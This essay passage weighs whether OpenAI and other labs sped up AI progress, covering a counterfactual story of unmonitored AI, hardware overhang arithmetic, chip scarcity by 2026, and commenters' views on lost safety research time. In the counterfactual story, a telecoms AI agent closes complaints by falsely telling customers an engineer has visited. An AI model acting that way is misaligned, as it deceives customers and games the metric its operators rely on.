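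A speculative essay from 2025 describes a world with no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, in which nobody important worries about AI safety. Language models appear quietly as a service that cloud companies sell to businesses. The companies don't pay people to rate the models' answers, because that is expensive and customers can deal with rude output themselves. By 2025 the models have taken over a good deal of office work, and few people have noticed.

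When things go wrong in this story, companies buy better monitoring software and nobody slows down. A telecoms company's AI agent, for example, learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. By the time companies discover that scaling works, chips are so cheap that a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train. By early 2027 they are spending billions and immediately putting models far beyond GPT-4 to work internally, so the slow start leads to a faster and less careful finish.

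The story is meant as a warning to people who assume that a world without safety-minded labs would simply have been slower, though its author admits that it is not evidence. It does show that their assumption also rests on an imagined history. As a counterfactual it has a serious flaw, because the fast finish depends on an event unrelated to OpenAI. In the story, European regulators press ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, into licensing its technology to several other firms, so chipmakers can expand much faster than in the real world. Without that invented licensing, companies that discovered scaling in 2027 would have had to wait for factories, and the finish would have been slower.

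### Hardware overhang

The story's fast finish is an extreme case of the hardware overhang that some people at OpenAI cited to defend early scaling. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that many at the company thought it safest for advanced AI to arrive soon but gradually.

Suppose the training compute of the largest models grows 4.5-fold a year, close to its real rate. A thousandfold increase then takes about 4.6 years. If everyone instead started three years later, but spare chips allowed tenfold growth a year, the same increase would take three years. The thousandfold mark would arrive only 1.4 years later than in the first history, and people would have 1.6 fewer years to study the models along the way. Whether the delay would be worth the lost study time depends on how much people could have learned before the models existed.

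Second Thoughts argues that there was a large overhang in 2022. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could switch to AI chips fairly easily. The essay estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. It also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would produce only about 170-fold growth by spring 2026, so the 1,000-fold figure requires much faster growth in the early years.

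By spring 2026, demand for computing capacity had outgrown supply. AI companies were tightening usage limits, and the rent for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips had begun to rise after years of falling. One analyst expected AI to use most of the memory chips produced worldwide that year. Second Thoughts predicts that by 2030 AI will use most advanced chip manufacturing, and that computing capacity could then no longer grow at its present rate.

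This is what supporters of early scaling would have predicted, since companies have used much of the spare capacity and further growth has to wait for new factories. But these events also fit the critics' reply that demand for chips creates supply. Factories could redirect capacity quickly, so in the first few years the boom mostly used up an existing overhang. Over a longer period, it also paid for data centres and factories that nobody would otherwise have built. Critics add that once chips became scarce, Altman himself asked the United Arab Emirates to invest massively in chip manufacturing, which seems inconsistent with trying to avoid a surplus of hardware.

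Chips can also be reused, so if somebody discovers a much more efficient way to train or run AI, every installed chip can use it, including those now answering customers' questions. There are far more installed chips than in 2022. So the boom has probably reduced the danger of a sudden jump from a surge in chip production but increased the danger of one from a new idea.

Overhang matters a good deal in a history without OpenAI, where the delay lasts years, but it hardly matters in the history without ChatGPT in 2022, because a delay of three and a half months is too short for many spare chips to accumulate.

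### Faster and worse

People who agree about how much time was lost can disagree about whether the loss did harm. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* presents the complaint against OpenAI by comparing it to an oil company. It imagines that environmentalists expect to have solar power ready by 2045, but ExxonMobil invents a fuel that will drown every major city by 2031. No promise to behave better later would satisfy them. According to the essay, OpenAI responds that researchers and society can prepare for powerful AI much faster once they have weaker versions of it.

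The essay accepts that using up time early could be worthwhile, but only if doing so gains extra time later, that later time is much more valuable, and everyone plays their part without a mistake. The essay is sceptical of all three conditions. For instance, a lab that hurries to gain a lead must keep it, but OpenAI erased the lead DeepMind thought it was building, and Anthropic has since done much the same to OpenAI.

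The commenter who guessed three to seven years drew a similar distinction between two simplified worlds. In one, advanced AI depends only on cheaper computing power, so OpenAI's work gave people models to study earlier but didn't change when advanced AI would arrive. In the other, advanced AI depends only on new ideas, so OpenAI brought its arrival forward by supplying some of them early. The commenter thought the real world was nearer to the second and judged OpenAI mostly harmful.

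One reply questioned the value of the lost years. Before language models, much alignment research assumed that an advanced AI would behave like a conventional computer program, and the person replying thought most of that work would have led nowhere. On this view, the useful time starts only when researchers have something like GPT-3 to study. If such models always appear a fixed number of years before advanced AI, OpenAI made both arrive earlier without reducing the useful time. The commenter summed up the disagreement in these terms, which the person replying accepted, and guessed that the gap was roughly fixed, because language models are impressive and useful enough to drive further progress.

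This reply holds only if early alignment research was almost worthless, and few of the people who did it would agree that it was. It also leaves out preparation outside the laboratory, such as drafting laws, which can begin without a language model.

Some people defend the launch because it frightened the public and politicians into taking AI seriously. But this counts in OpenAI's favour only if, without the launch, the scare would have come when AI was more capable. A later chatbot would also have frightened people, and if it had been only as capable as ChatGPT, the launch would only have made the scare happen sooner.

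*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* raises the possibility that Anthropic's ambition to automate AI research could make the race worse without making it faster. Other companies might already be going as fast as they can, but Anthropic's example might still persuade more companies and governments to join the race and treat one another as enemies. The author thinks this is more likely than a large effect on timelines, and expects that a credible move away from racing by Anthropic would help, depending on how the company did it.

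Christiano and Habryka, whose estimates in weeks started the argument, thought the number of weeks was probably less important than other effects. Christiano suspected that the number of people entering the field mattered more. Habryka was most worried that Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the independent labs, were now both in the race and would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation, because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't.
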